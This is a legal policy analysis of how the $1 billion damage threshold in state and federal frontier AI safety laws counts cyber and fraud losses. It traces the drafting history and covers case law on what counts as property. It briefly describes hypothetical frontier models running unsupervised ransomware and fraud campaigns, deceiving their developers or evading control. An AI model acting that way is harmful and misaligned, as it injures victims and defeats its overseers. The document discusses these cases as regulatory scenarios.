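# Dollar thresholds for cyber damage in frontier AI laws, and how many small losses are counted

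## What the dollar threshold does, and the shapes cyber losses take

A frontier AI law puts duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three American states have one. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. All three laws organise their duties around the defined term "catastrophic risk". They measure catastrophe both by casualties (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured) and by money (more than $1 billion of property damage or loss from a single incident).

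That sum is the dollar threshold. It matters most for cyberattacks and fraud, which can cost a great deal but seldom kill anyone, so they will rarely meet the casualty threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the dollar threshold at $500 million, while the federal FRONTIER Act bill sets it at $1 billion.

### Whom the laws cover, and what hangs on the term

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds these tests materially identical in all three. The revenue test is easy to confuse with SB 1047's $500 million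 damage threshold, but the two are unrelated.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of documents on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the capability levels at which it thinks a model could pose such a risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", another defined term, which includes a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

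The same term limits whistleblower protection. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they reasonably believe that what they disclose shows a breach of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a purely financial loss would therefore be protected only if they reasonably believed that the disclosure also showed such a danger or a breach of the statute. New York's statute has no whistleblower section.

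So most of these duties don't cover a harm outside the definition, however large or likely it is. The threshold triggers disclosure. None of the three laws makes a developer pay for the billion dollars of damage, and liability for that loss is left to other law. The penalties are small compared with the threshold, and they apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

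As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firms Wiley and Morrison Foerster give the signing dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, respectively.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
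| Date of signing | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
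| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### The definition, element by element

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, contains the full definition, which is one long sentence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording, so a reading of California's version applies to all three.

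It begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the statute doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as foreseeable or material. One assessor might consider a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss material, while another might consider it negligible, and both could use the text to justify their judgments.

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This is a weaker link than causing it, and the model need not be the main cause. Under a separate exclusion, harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model's contribution was immaterial. Cyberattacks nearly always involve other software (the flawed program, the attacker's scanning tools), so in practice the argument will be about how much the model added. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue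 that some other person or factor was responsible.

SB 53 does not adjust its dollar threshold for inflation. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold. In New York and Illinois, agencies must write yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the threshold.

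The "damage to, or loss of, property" must exceed $1 billion. The property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count. How much of a typical cyber loss qualifies is a separate legal question.

The damage must also arise "from a single incident" (the single-incident test), but the statute does not define "incident". It defines "critical safety incident" only as a list of events to report, one of which refers back to catastrophic risk and so to the undefined word. Nothing in the list establishes where one incident ends and the next begins. An incident might be one intrusion, everything that one piece of malicious code does, or a whole criminal campaign, and the choice can change the total by a factor of thousands. The statute does not define "cyberattack" either, and the New York and Illinois texts define neither term. New York's oversight office could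 define both through its power to make rules implementing the law. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only on which federal reporting regimes may replace the state's own, so the Attorney General and the courts will probably have to decide what "incident" means there. Under the act, courts should construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

Last, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

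- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most cyber losses would have to count under the second item. Theft there includes "theft by false pretense", the legal term for taking property by lying, which covers much of what people ordinarily call fraud. Because of the item's condition on oversight, a criminal who directs a model step by step could do $1 billion of damage without any of it counting under this item. If the model ran some intrusions in a campaign alone and a person steered the rest, it seems that only losses from the unsupervised ones would count toward the total.

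### A forecast before the event, a test after it

The laws use the same $1 billion in two different ways, and the two call for different evidence.

A developer writing its framework or assessing a new model has to judge whether the model could foreseeably contribute to a loss as large as the dollar threshold. It has no losses to add up yet, so it must rely on evidence about what the model can do, what criminals might try, and how much past attacks cost. SB 53 allows the capability thresholds in a framework to "include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer could set a lower tier for smaller financial harms, but the law does not require one.

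Afterwards, the figure helps determine whether the developer must report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A purely financial loss is therefore reportable in its own right only under the fourth, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the plainest reading, the risk has materialised only once the loss has passed $1 billion. A looser reading would include smaller harm from an event that could foreseeably have grown that big. The wording does not rule this out, but "materialization" fits it poorly.

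California's whistleblower chapter has a slightly different list, in which tampering with or stealing model weights counts if it causes property damage of any amount. This list helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the duty to report.

The reporting deadlines suit sudden disasters better than losses that add up slowly. California's 15 days run from the developer's discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose an attack in March looks like a $300 million loss in its first week, and the victims' accounts bring the total above $1 billion in October. On the plain reading, both periods start in October at the earliest, and only if the developer hears of the new total. A developer that keeps records can see how people used its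 model, but it has no view of the victims' accounts.

### Three shapes of the same loss

Cyber losses can reach the threshold in very different ways. The three invented cases below each cost $1.2 billion and involve a frontier model acting without human supervision, so only the shape of the loss varies.

In the first case, the model breaks into a car maker's network and plants ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. The factories shut down for five weeks. Rebuilding the computer systems costs $200 million, and business interruption, the income a firm loses while it cannot operate, adds another $1 billion. One attack on one company clearly meets the single-incident test, but it is unclear whether an idle factory is "damage to, or loss of, property". If only the rebuilding counts, the loss is a fifth of what the law requires.

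The second case is a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. The model inserts malicious code into an update of a payroll program. Four thousand firms install the update and lose an average of $300,000 each. This is a cascading loss, in which one act leads to losses at firms the attacker may never have heard of. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, can spread the damage further. The malware NotPetya caused a cascading loss in 2017, when it spread around the world from an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

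The payroll attack seems like a single incident because a single act set it off, but somebody still has to collect and add 4,000 loss figures, most of them from firms with no reason to publish theirs. It can also be unclear which losses belong to the incident. If another criminal copies the code two months later and sends it to new victims, the new losses may belong to the first incident or to a second one.

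In the third case, the model spends a year posing as relatives, suppliers and bank staff, and defrauds 60,000 people of $20,000 each. These are diffuse losses, meaning many separate losses that are each far below the threshold but together exceed it. If each victim counts as a separate incident, the largest incident is $20,000, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, and the fraud doesn't meet the definition. If the whole campaign counts as one incident, it exceeds the threshold by $200 million.

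The text gives some support to each side. The listed item refers to a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can mean a long course of action as well as one act. But the word "single" must exclude something, and harm to thousands of unconnected victims over twelve months seems the most obvious candidate.

Even under the campaign reading, large total losses can fall below the threshold if the criminals are unconnected. Suppose that the same 60,000 frauds come from 500 criminals who have never met, each leaving the same model to run unattended. Each campaign then takes $2.4 million, far below the threshold, although the victims have lost as much as before and the same developer's model was used in every theft.

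Whether a dollar threshold suits cyber losses therefore depends on what counts as damage, since much of the cost of an attack is lost income and recovery work. It also depends on how anyone would estimate such losses, before or after the event, and trace them to a particular model, and on whether a test applied to one incident at a time misses crime spread over many victims.

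## How the wording moved from related incidents to a single incident

All three state laws depend on the word "incident" but don't define it, though their drafting history gives some clues to its meaning. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the drafters of two California bills counted losses first by related incidents, then by a series of cyberattacks, then by a scheme or course of conduct, and finally by a single incident. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act adopted the single-incident wording.

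### SB 1047 added losses together

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By March 20, the bill had two tests that each required at least $500 million in damage. One covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the other covered a model that acted autonomously in a way that would be criminal if a human did it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the March 20 version, includes no rule for adding separate losses together in its summary of the bill.

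By April 8, the first test had an aggregation rule, a rule for when separate losses count as one. The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers damage to critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The June wording was almost the same. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the damage could occur "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents".

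The April text defines neither "incident" nor "related". Two intrusions might be related because the same gang carried them out, because they exploited the same software flaw, or because both attackers used the same AI model. Under the last reading, a developer would have had to consider the combined damage from every attack that its model made possible.

The rule applied only to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would debilitate the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A series of attacks on power companies would have qualified, but thefts from thousands of private bank accounts probably would not have. Those thefts would have come under the second test, which had no wording on how to count losses.

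Both houses passed the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. This enrolled version, which went to the governor, no longer refers to related incidents. Its first test now covered a model conducting "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for one. A series usually implies some connection between its parts, so the change may have made little difference to how losses were counted. The wording about instructions probably mattered more. The April text had covered attacks that a model could be used to enable, if they would have been significantly more difficult without it. The final text covered a model that helped a human attacker only if it gave precise instructions.

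The second test covered at least $500 million of damage from a model "engaging in conduct" with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a crime for a human. It did not mention an incident or a series of incidents. Read literally, it would have counted all the damage one model did through such conduct, no matter how many people had set it running. But a court might have tied the $500 million to one offence, because the conduct had to constitute "a crime", in the singular. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court will rule on this.

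The enrolled bill also had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". The catch-all had no dollar figure of its own, so a prosecutor could have argued that it covered a very large fraud even if the fraud failed both money tests.

### SB 53 counted a scheme, then only an incident

Wiener's next bill was SB 53, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes the text as it stood on July 8. The dollar threshold had doubled to more than $1 billion. The loss had to be "damage to rights in money or property" and arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

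A year-long fraud run by one group is plainly a scheme, so under that phrase the losses of all its victims would have counted toward one total. The word "single" most naturally applies to all three nouns, so the losses from two separate schemes would not have been added together. The enacted law leaves open whether the losses from one long-running fraud are added together.

Two other features of the July text brought more financial losses within its scope. It treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability whether or not a human was in charge, so an attack that a criminal directed step by step could count. It also required developers to report any loss of control over a model that caused financial or property damage, however small. The $1 billion threshold therefore mattered less for incident reports than it does now.

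The committee proposed a set of amendments for the hearing, and Wiener agreed to them. The amendments lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and changed "damage to rights in money or property" to "damage to, or loss of, property". They left the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" in the same sentence unchanged, so in mid-July neither Wiener nor the committee seems to have thought it needed changing.

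By September 5, the bill's definition no longer included related incidents. The second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written for a hearing on September 11, describes a definition in which the loss must arise from "a single incident." A model also now had to carry out a cyberattack itself, with no meaningful human oversight, and assisting a human attacker no longer qualified. Loss of control became reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury.

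Three changes within eight weeks therefore made an organised fraud campaign harder to count. The campaign was no longer clearly a single incident, losses from frauds that people supervised stopped counting, and a developer no longer had to report a smaller financial loss from a model that had escaped control.

### Who asked for the cut

The drafters removed the phrase after July 16, most probably in the September 5 amendments. By then they had merged the definition of "dangerous capability" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", which meant rewriting the sentence that contained the phrase.

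The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to this wording in July on behalf of a coalition of technology trade groups. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the coalition called the definition "contradictory" because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and said this was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The coalition opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. It also argued that developers' safety protocols should ideally leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats.

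The charge of contradiction is weak because the phrase listed three alternatives joined by "or", and a law can cover several alternatives without contradicting itself. But the coalition was right that the extra words widened the bill, since a scheme can include thousands of incidents.

According to the committee's September analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis lists thirteen changes, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention the removal of the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The closest item is "narrowing and refining various definitions". The committee's staff must have noticed the removal, because they updated their own commentary to refer to a single incident, but they gave no reason for it.

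The cut was most likely a response to the coalition's complaint. The evidence is circumstantial. The coalition made a specific request, the change matches it, and there is a general statement that the amendments responded to opponents. The request alone is weak evidence, because the coalition also asked for things it didn't get, such as rules based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

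The drafters may instead have cut "course of conduct" to avoid repetition, since the redrafted sentence would have referred to a "course of conduct" involving a model "engaging in conduct". But that wouldn't explain why they also cut "scheme".

The phrase "engaging in conduct" in the enacted law gives some support to treating a long campaign as one incident, but an earlier draft plainly covered campaigns, and legislators dropped its wording before passing the bill. A developer's lawyer would argue that they meant to leave campaigns out. The Attorney General could reply that nobody recorded such an intention, and that the act requires courts to read it liberally. The developer seems to have the better argument, although an unexplained deletion is weaker evidence than a stated reason would be.

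### The same frauds under each wording

The hypothetical year-long fraud from the previous section, in which an unsupervised model takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, shows how much the changes in wording could matter.

On a broad reading of the second test in the enrolled SB 1047, the campaign's losses would have reached the $500 million threshold with the 25,000th victim. Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, the campaign counts as one scheme, and its losses would have passed $1 billion with the 50,001st victim. Under the enacted text of SB 53, the result depends on whether a court treats the whole year as one incident.

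If the same frauds came from 500 criminals who had never met, the total would still have counted on the broad reading of SB 1047, because the test depended on what the model did, not who used it. The total would not count under the July text of SB 53, because 500 unconnected criminals are running 500 schemes. Restoring the words removed in September would therefore help with organised campaigns, but not with many small criminals using the same model.

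The wording matters much less for the payroll-software attack from the previous section, because the losses of all 4,000 firms come from one act. Those losses could plausibly count together under the second test in SB 1047 and under both versions of SB 53.

SB 1047 defined harm more widely than SB 53 and also imposed heavier duties. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, whereas SB 53, which California adopted, mainly requires disclosure.

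### New York, Illinois and Congress adopted the final wording

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act while SB 53 was still under discussion. That version also had a $1 billion threshold, in its definition of "critical harm", but no single-incident clause.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that became final in March 2026, repeals the whole article containing that text and replaces it. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's almost word for word, including the reference to "a single incident", so New York adopted the clause along with other California wording. The legislative findings that the two states share concern disclosure and the prompt reporting of incidents. They don't address how to count losses, and nothing in them suggests that New York's legislators considered this clause separately.

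New York shortened one of California's findings. AGORA's copy of the California statute lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the sources of catastrophic risk, while the matching sentence in New York's version refers to catastrophic risks in general. California's wording gives slightly more support to the view that its legislature had cyber losses in mind.

Some law-firm notes on the RAISE Act still describe the repealed text. Signs of this include the term "critical harm" and maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act sets those maximums at $1 million and $3 million.

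Illinois used the same definition in SB 315, including the single-incident test that California had settled on ten months earlier.

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the U.S. House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office describes it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as part of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It is one of several federal proposals, and Trahan has since revised it, so the July wording may not be current.

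The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same $1 billion threshold and single-incident test as the state laws. The sponsors evidently regard the test as a main feature, since the one-sentence summary of the definition in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) includes the words "in a single incident". Like the state laws, the bill does not include "incident" in its list of definitions.

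The first of three differences that affect financial losses concerns human attackers. In the state laws, helping someone build a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The FRONTIER Act adds a "cyber weapon" to this list, if the help is not publicly available. If a criminal used a model to write a destructive worm and then released it personally, the loss could therefore count under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether ordinary ransomware would qualify.

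The reporting duty is also wider. Under the July text, theft of model weights and loss of control of a model are critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. If a model escaped control and caused a $50 million loss, the escape alone would make the incident reportable, regardless of the total damage.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk has more effect here than in the states. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers and ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That definition includes the single-incident test, so an assessor who expected a model to contribute to $3 billion of fraud, spread over many unconnected victims, would not have to weigh that loss against the benefits.

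| Version | Sum | Unit of counting | Kind of damage | Adjustment of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | At least $500 million | Critical infrastructure: "a single incident or multiple related incidents". Autonomous crime: no rule | Damage | None in the definition |
| SB 1047, enrolled August 2024 | At least $500 million | Critical infrastructure: "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Autonomous crime: no rule | Damage | Yearly, with California consumer prices, from 2026 |
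| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than $1 billion | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Damage to rights in money or property | None; regulations could update only "large developer" |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than $1 billion | "a single incident" | Damage to, or loss of, property, except share value | None; yearly review covers other definitions |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than $1 billion | "a single incident" (the 2025 text had no such clause) | Same as SB 53 | None automatic; yearly reports from 2028 can recommend changes |
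| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than $1 billion | "a single incident" | Same as SB 53 | None automatic; yearly reports from 2029 can recommend changes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than $1 billion | "a single incident" | Same as SB 53 | None; officials could raise only the tests for who is covered |

### Where $500 million and $1 billion came from

The committees' summaries of SB 1047 list the $500 million threshold without deriving it from anything, such as the cost of past cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to giving a reason for $1 billion when it remarked in July 2025 that, because the threshold is high, "only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason for a high threshold, but it would apply equally well to $500 million or $5 billion.

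One of the committee's amendments suggests that the $1 billion figure was a rough judgment. The July 8 text set the two thresholds at 100 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The committee then lowered the first threshold to 50 people but kept the second at $1 billion, which raised the ratio to $20 million per person. If the drafters had set both thresholds by one calculation of how severe a catastrophe must be, changing one should have changed the other. The committee did not discuss the ratio in its explanation of the amendments.

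The veto of SB 1047 doesn't explain the doubling either. In the passages the committee reprinted, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Neither objection concerns the damage threshold. The doubling did fit the general aim of SB 53, which the committee described as much narrower than SB 1047, but nobody gave this as the reason.

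In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, called a test based on $100 million of computing costs "arbitrary". The test would decide which developers the bill covered. The definition then before the committee had no such test, so the group may have been responding to an earlier draft. It argued that a cost test could cover developers of harmless systems and miss smaller models that were dangerous. This argument does not directly address how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe.

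The same group complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds". That is hard to reconcile with a definition that specified $1 billion and 100 people. The complaint is more persuasive about the other parts of the definition, such as how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

The Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that a threshold based on the size of the loss fails to pick out the risks special to advanced AI, because criminals already use ordinary computers and the internet for ransomware attacks that cause large financial losses. Raising the threshold wouldn't answer this objection, since older tools could in principle cause a loss of any size.

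The committee based its answer on the list of dangerous capabilities, not on the dollar threshold. It argued that before frontier models, each capability on the list would have required expert knowledge. Its example was a large cyberattack, which once needed a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses to exploit. The list is supposed to identify what is new about AI, and the dollar threshold only removes the smaller cases. This division is reasonable, but it means that the argument for regulating these capabilities provides no basis for choosing between $500 million and $1 billion.

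### Inflation and the fixed sum

SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold every year from 2026 in line with California consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $100. It would have adjusted its training-cost thresholds the same way. SB 53 has no such clause for its $1 billion threshold, and its yearly review of definitions doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains that threshold.

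The July 2025 version had the same gap, since it let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation but not the damage threshold. By September, legislators had replaced that power with advice from the Department of Technology, whose review still left out the damage threshold. Both of the committee's analyses quote the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which recommended that policymakers have ways "to update specific quantitative values". The committee applied this recommendation only to which developers the bill should cover.

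The $1 billion threshold is not indexed to inflation, so it becomes easier to reach as prices rise. If inflation runs at 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so an attack that does the same real harm will be more likely to count. The law will therefore slowly cover more attacks, whereas the change from a scheme to a single incident made it cover fewer. Inflation has the smaller effect, since it would take decades to halve the threshold's real value.

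The move from $500 million to $1 billion was much more than an adjustment for inflation. At 3% inflation a year, the indexed threshold in SB 1047 would have taken about 24 years to reach $1 billion.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending that determine which developers are covered. The Under Secretary would have to take inflation into account and review these thresholds at least every two years, but could not change the $1 billion damage threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the other thresholds and Congress left this one alone, the act would come to cover fewer developers, while smaller losses in real terms would count as catastrophic.

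## Which losses count as damage to property

The successive drafts also changed which losses count toward the total. SB 1047 counted "damage" without qualification, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", and the enacted laws count "damage to, or loss of, property". The wording matters because a cyberattack can cause large financial losses without damaging any equipment. Practising Law Institute's *Insurance Coverage for Data Breaches* (2021), a guide for lawyers, lists business interruption, extortion demands, failure to meet obligations to others, damaged reputation, and lost or distorted data among the risks. Of these, only the loss or distortion of data is plainly harm to something that somebody owns.

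Court decisions about similar wording in disputes over insurance, negligence, stolen property and hacking give some idea of how judges might read the enacted phrase. None of the decisions discussed here interprets a frontier AI law, so they don't settle the question.

### What each wording adds and drops

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), did not specify what had to be damaged. Under its test for autonomous crime, the model's conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, "property damage, or property loss", and the resulting "damage" had to reach $500 million. The drafters mentioned property when describing the conduct but not when setting the sum, which suggests that "damage" was a wide term. A court would therefore probably have let the sum include lost income and legal costs,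 and nothing in the definition excluded a fall in share value.

The phrase "rights in money or property" is narrower in one respect, because a right in money is a legal claim to it, such as a depositor's claim on a bank or a supplier's claim on an unpaid invoice. A shop has no such claim to money from future sales, so its lost sales would have been hard to count unless the customers had already signed contracts.

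New York's original RAISE Act used almost the same phrase. A 2025 print of the bill from the New York State Legislature has "damages", which in law usually means the money a court awards for a harm, so the plural might have tied the sum to what victims could win in court. But *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the bill as passed, has "damage", so lawyers may have attached little weight to the difference. The 2025 print neither defined property nor excluded equity. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has "damages to rights in property", with no mention of money.

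The enacted phrase drops "rights in" and "money". It adds "loss of", defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and excludes the loss of value of equity. Dropping "money" probably changes little, because money is a form of property. Adding "loss of" helps cover theft, since a thief who takes money does not damage it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shortens this to "property damage", and a reader relying on that summary could wrongly conclude that stolen money doesn't count.

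In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the definition of property applies only to the chapter on developers' duties. The whistleblower chapter uses the term without defining it. But that chapter repeats the equity exclusion, which would be unnecessary if only tangible property counted there, because shares are intangible.

### Stolen money and ransoms

Stolen money is the easiest loss to count as damage to property. A bank balance is intangible property because it is a debt the bank owes its customer. Legislators also listed theft among the crimes a model might commit, so they probably meant to include the stolen money.

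Payments that criminals divert before they reach the victim are slightly harder to classify. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (2025) held that a company had not suffered "property damage" under an insurance policy when it missed out on funds it had never possessed. The company might have had a contractual right to the funds, but the policy covered only tangible property. Under the AI laws, that right would be intangible property, so the reasoning suggests that the loss would count.

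The hypothetical year-long fraud consists entirely of stolen money, so its full $1.2 billion is loss of property on any sensible reading.

A ransom should count too, because the laws list extortion alongside theft. A developer might argue that the victim chose to pay, but extortion means using threats to make someone agree to hand over property.

### Destroyed, encrypted and copied data

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a wide view of intangible property in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). A fraudster had used a forged letter to get a registrar to transfer the domain name sex.com, which belonged to Gary Kremen. The court held that a domain name is property under California law and that its owner can sue if someone wrongfully takes it. To decide whether the domain name was property, the court asked whether the interest could be precisely defined, whether someone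 could have exclusive control of it, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to that control.

A customer database or cryptocurrency holdings would seem to pass this test, but a firm's expected sales would not, because no firm has exclusive control over its customers. The decision is a limited guide because a federal court was applying state law without a ruling from California's supreme court on the point, and it did not decide how to value harm to intangible property.

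Insurance cases seem at first to suggest that lost data is not damage to property. In *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins.* (California Court of Appeal, 2003), an insurance agency lost its client database during an update, apparently because an operator pressed the delete key. The agency claimed about $54,000 for restoring the data and $209,000 for lost income and productivity. Its policy covered only "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. The court held that information has no material existence, so losing it without losing the disk that stores it is not a physical loss.

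The AI laws leave out "direct" and "physical" and expressly include intangible property, so the reason the agency lost its case is a reason to count data under these laws. Other courts have disagreed about whether data is physical. For The Defense's *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance* (2010) describes *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), in which a federal court in Arizona held that losing data was physical damage to the computer equipment. Under the AI laws, data should count whether or not it is physical.

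Ransomware usually leaves files in place but makes them unreadable. This is damage in the ordinary sense, because the owner can't use the files. The natural measure of the damage is the cost of restoring them, or their value if they can't be restored.

Copied data is a harder case because the owner still has it. JD Supra's *Employee Theft of Electronic Data Is Not Direct Physical Damage* reports that a court applying Texas law rejected an insurance claim of this kind, but that court too relied on the word "physical". The better argument for counting copied data is that a trade secret is worth less once a rival has it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the southeast, has defined a "loss" as "the diminution of value of something". Hunton's *Dust Obscures Eleventh Circuit's Ruling on Direct Physical Loss* criticises the court for taking this definition from a legal dictionary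 instead of everyday usage. People don't usually say they have lost something they still have, so a developer could fairly argue for leaving copied data out.

### Income lost while systems are down

Lost income is often the largest cyber loss and the hardest to classify. *What Constitutes Physical Loss or Damage in a Property Insurance Policy* (Johnson, 2019) treats pure financial losses, loss of functionality and stored data as separate questions. Even if data is property, the income a firm earns with it may not be.

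The insurance agency's policy covered lost business income under a separate form, and only if a physical loss of property had interrupted the business. The California Court of Appeal observed that lost income "is not itself a physical loss". The AI laws have no clause like the one insurers write when they want to cover lost income.

However, courts often measure harm to property partly by what the owner loses while the property is out of use. If a careless driver damages a trucking company's truck, the company can usually claim the cost of the repair and the income it lost during the repair. By that measure, "damage to property" of more than $1 billion could include the income a factory loses because ransomware has disabled its computers.

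A California insurance decision gives this view some support. In *Thee Sombrero v. Scottsdale Insurance* (2018), a city had revoked the permit for a nightclub, and the building's owner sought to recover the value the building lost as a result. My Construction Expert explains that the appeals court treated this as a loss of use of the building, although the permit was intangible. But the dispute concerned insurance wording about "loss of use", which the AI laws lack, and the owner was claiming a fall in the building's value rather than lost revenue.

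In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for "purely economic losses", meaning financial losses that don't come from injury to a person or to property. The businesses had sued a gas company for income they lost after a leak at its storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. The court worried that it would have no workable way to limit such claims, since each business that lost customers also had suppliers and employees who lost income.

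The economic-loss rule treats the hacked firm differently from firms that only depend on it. If ransomware damages a car maker's systems, the car maker's lost income comes from harm to its own property. A parts supplier whose computers still work but whose orders stop has suffered a purely economic loss.

The rule is only an analogy, since it decides who can sue a careless company, and it has exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship. It focuses on physical injury to property, so a court might treat all income lost through damaged data as purely economic. The court's worry about unlimited liability applies less here, because the AI laws don't make developers compensate the victims.

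### Recovery work and the federal hacking law

After an attack, a firm pays to investigate the intrusion, rebuild its systems, answer customers and strengthen its defences. The cost of rebuilding is a standard measure of damage to the systems. The other costs are less directly related to the property.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, defines "damage" and "loss" separately. Damage is any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Loss is any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition. Lost revenue and other consequential costs also count if they result from an interruption of service. A firm would have difficulty claiming the extra cost of making its network safer than it was before as restoration.

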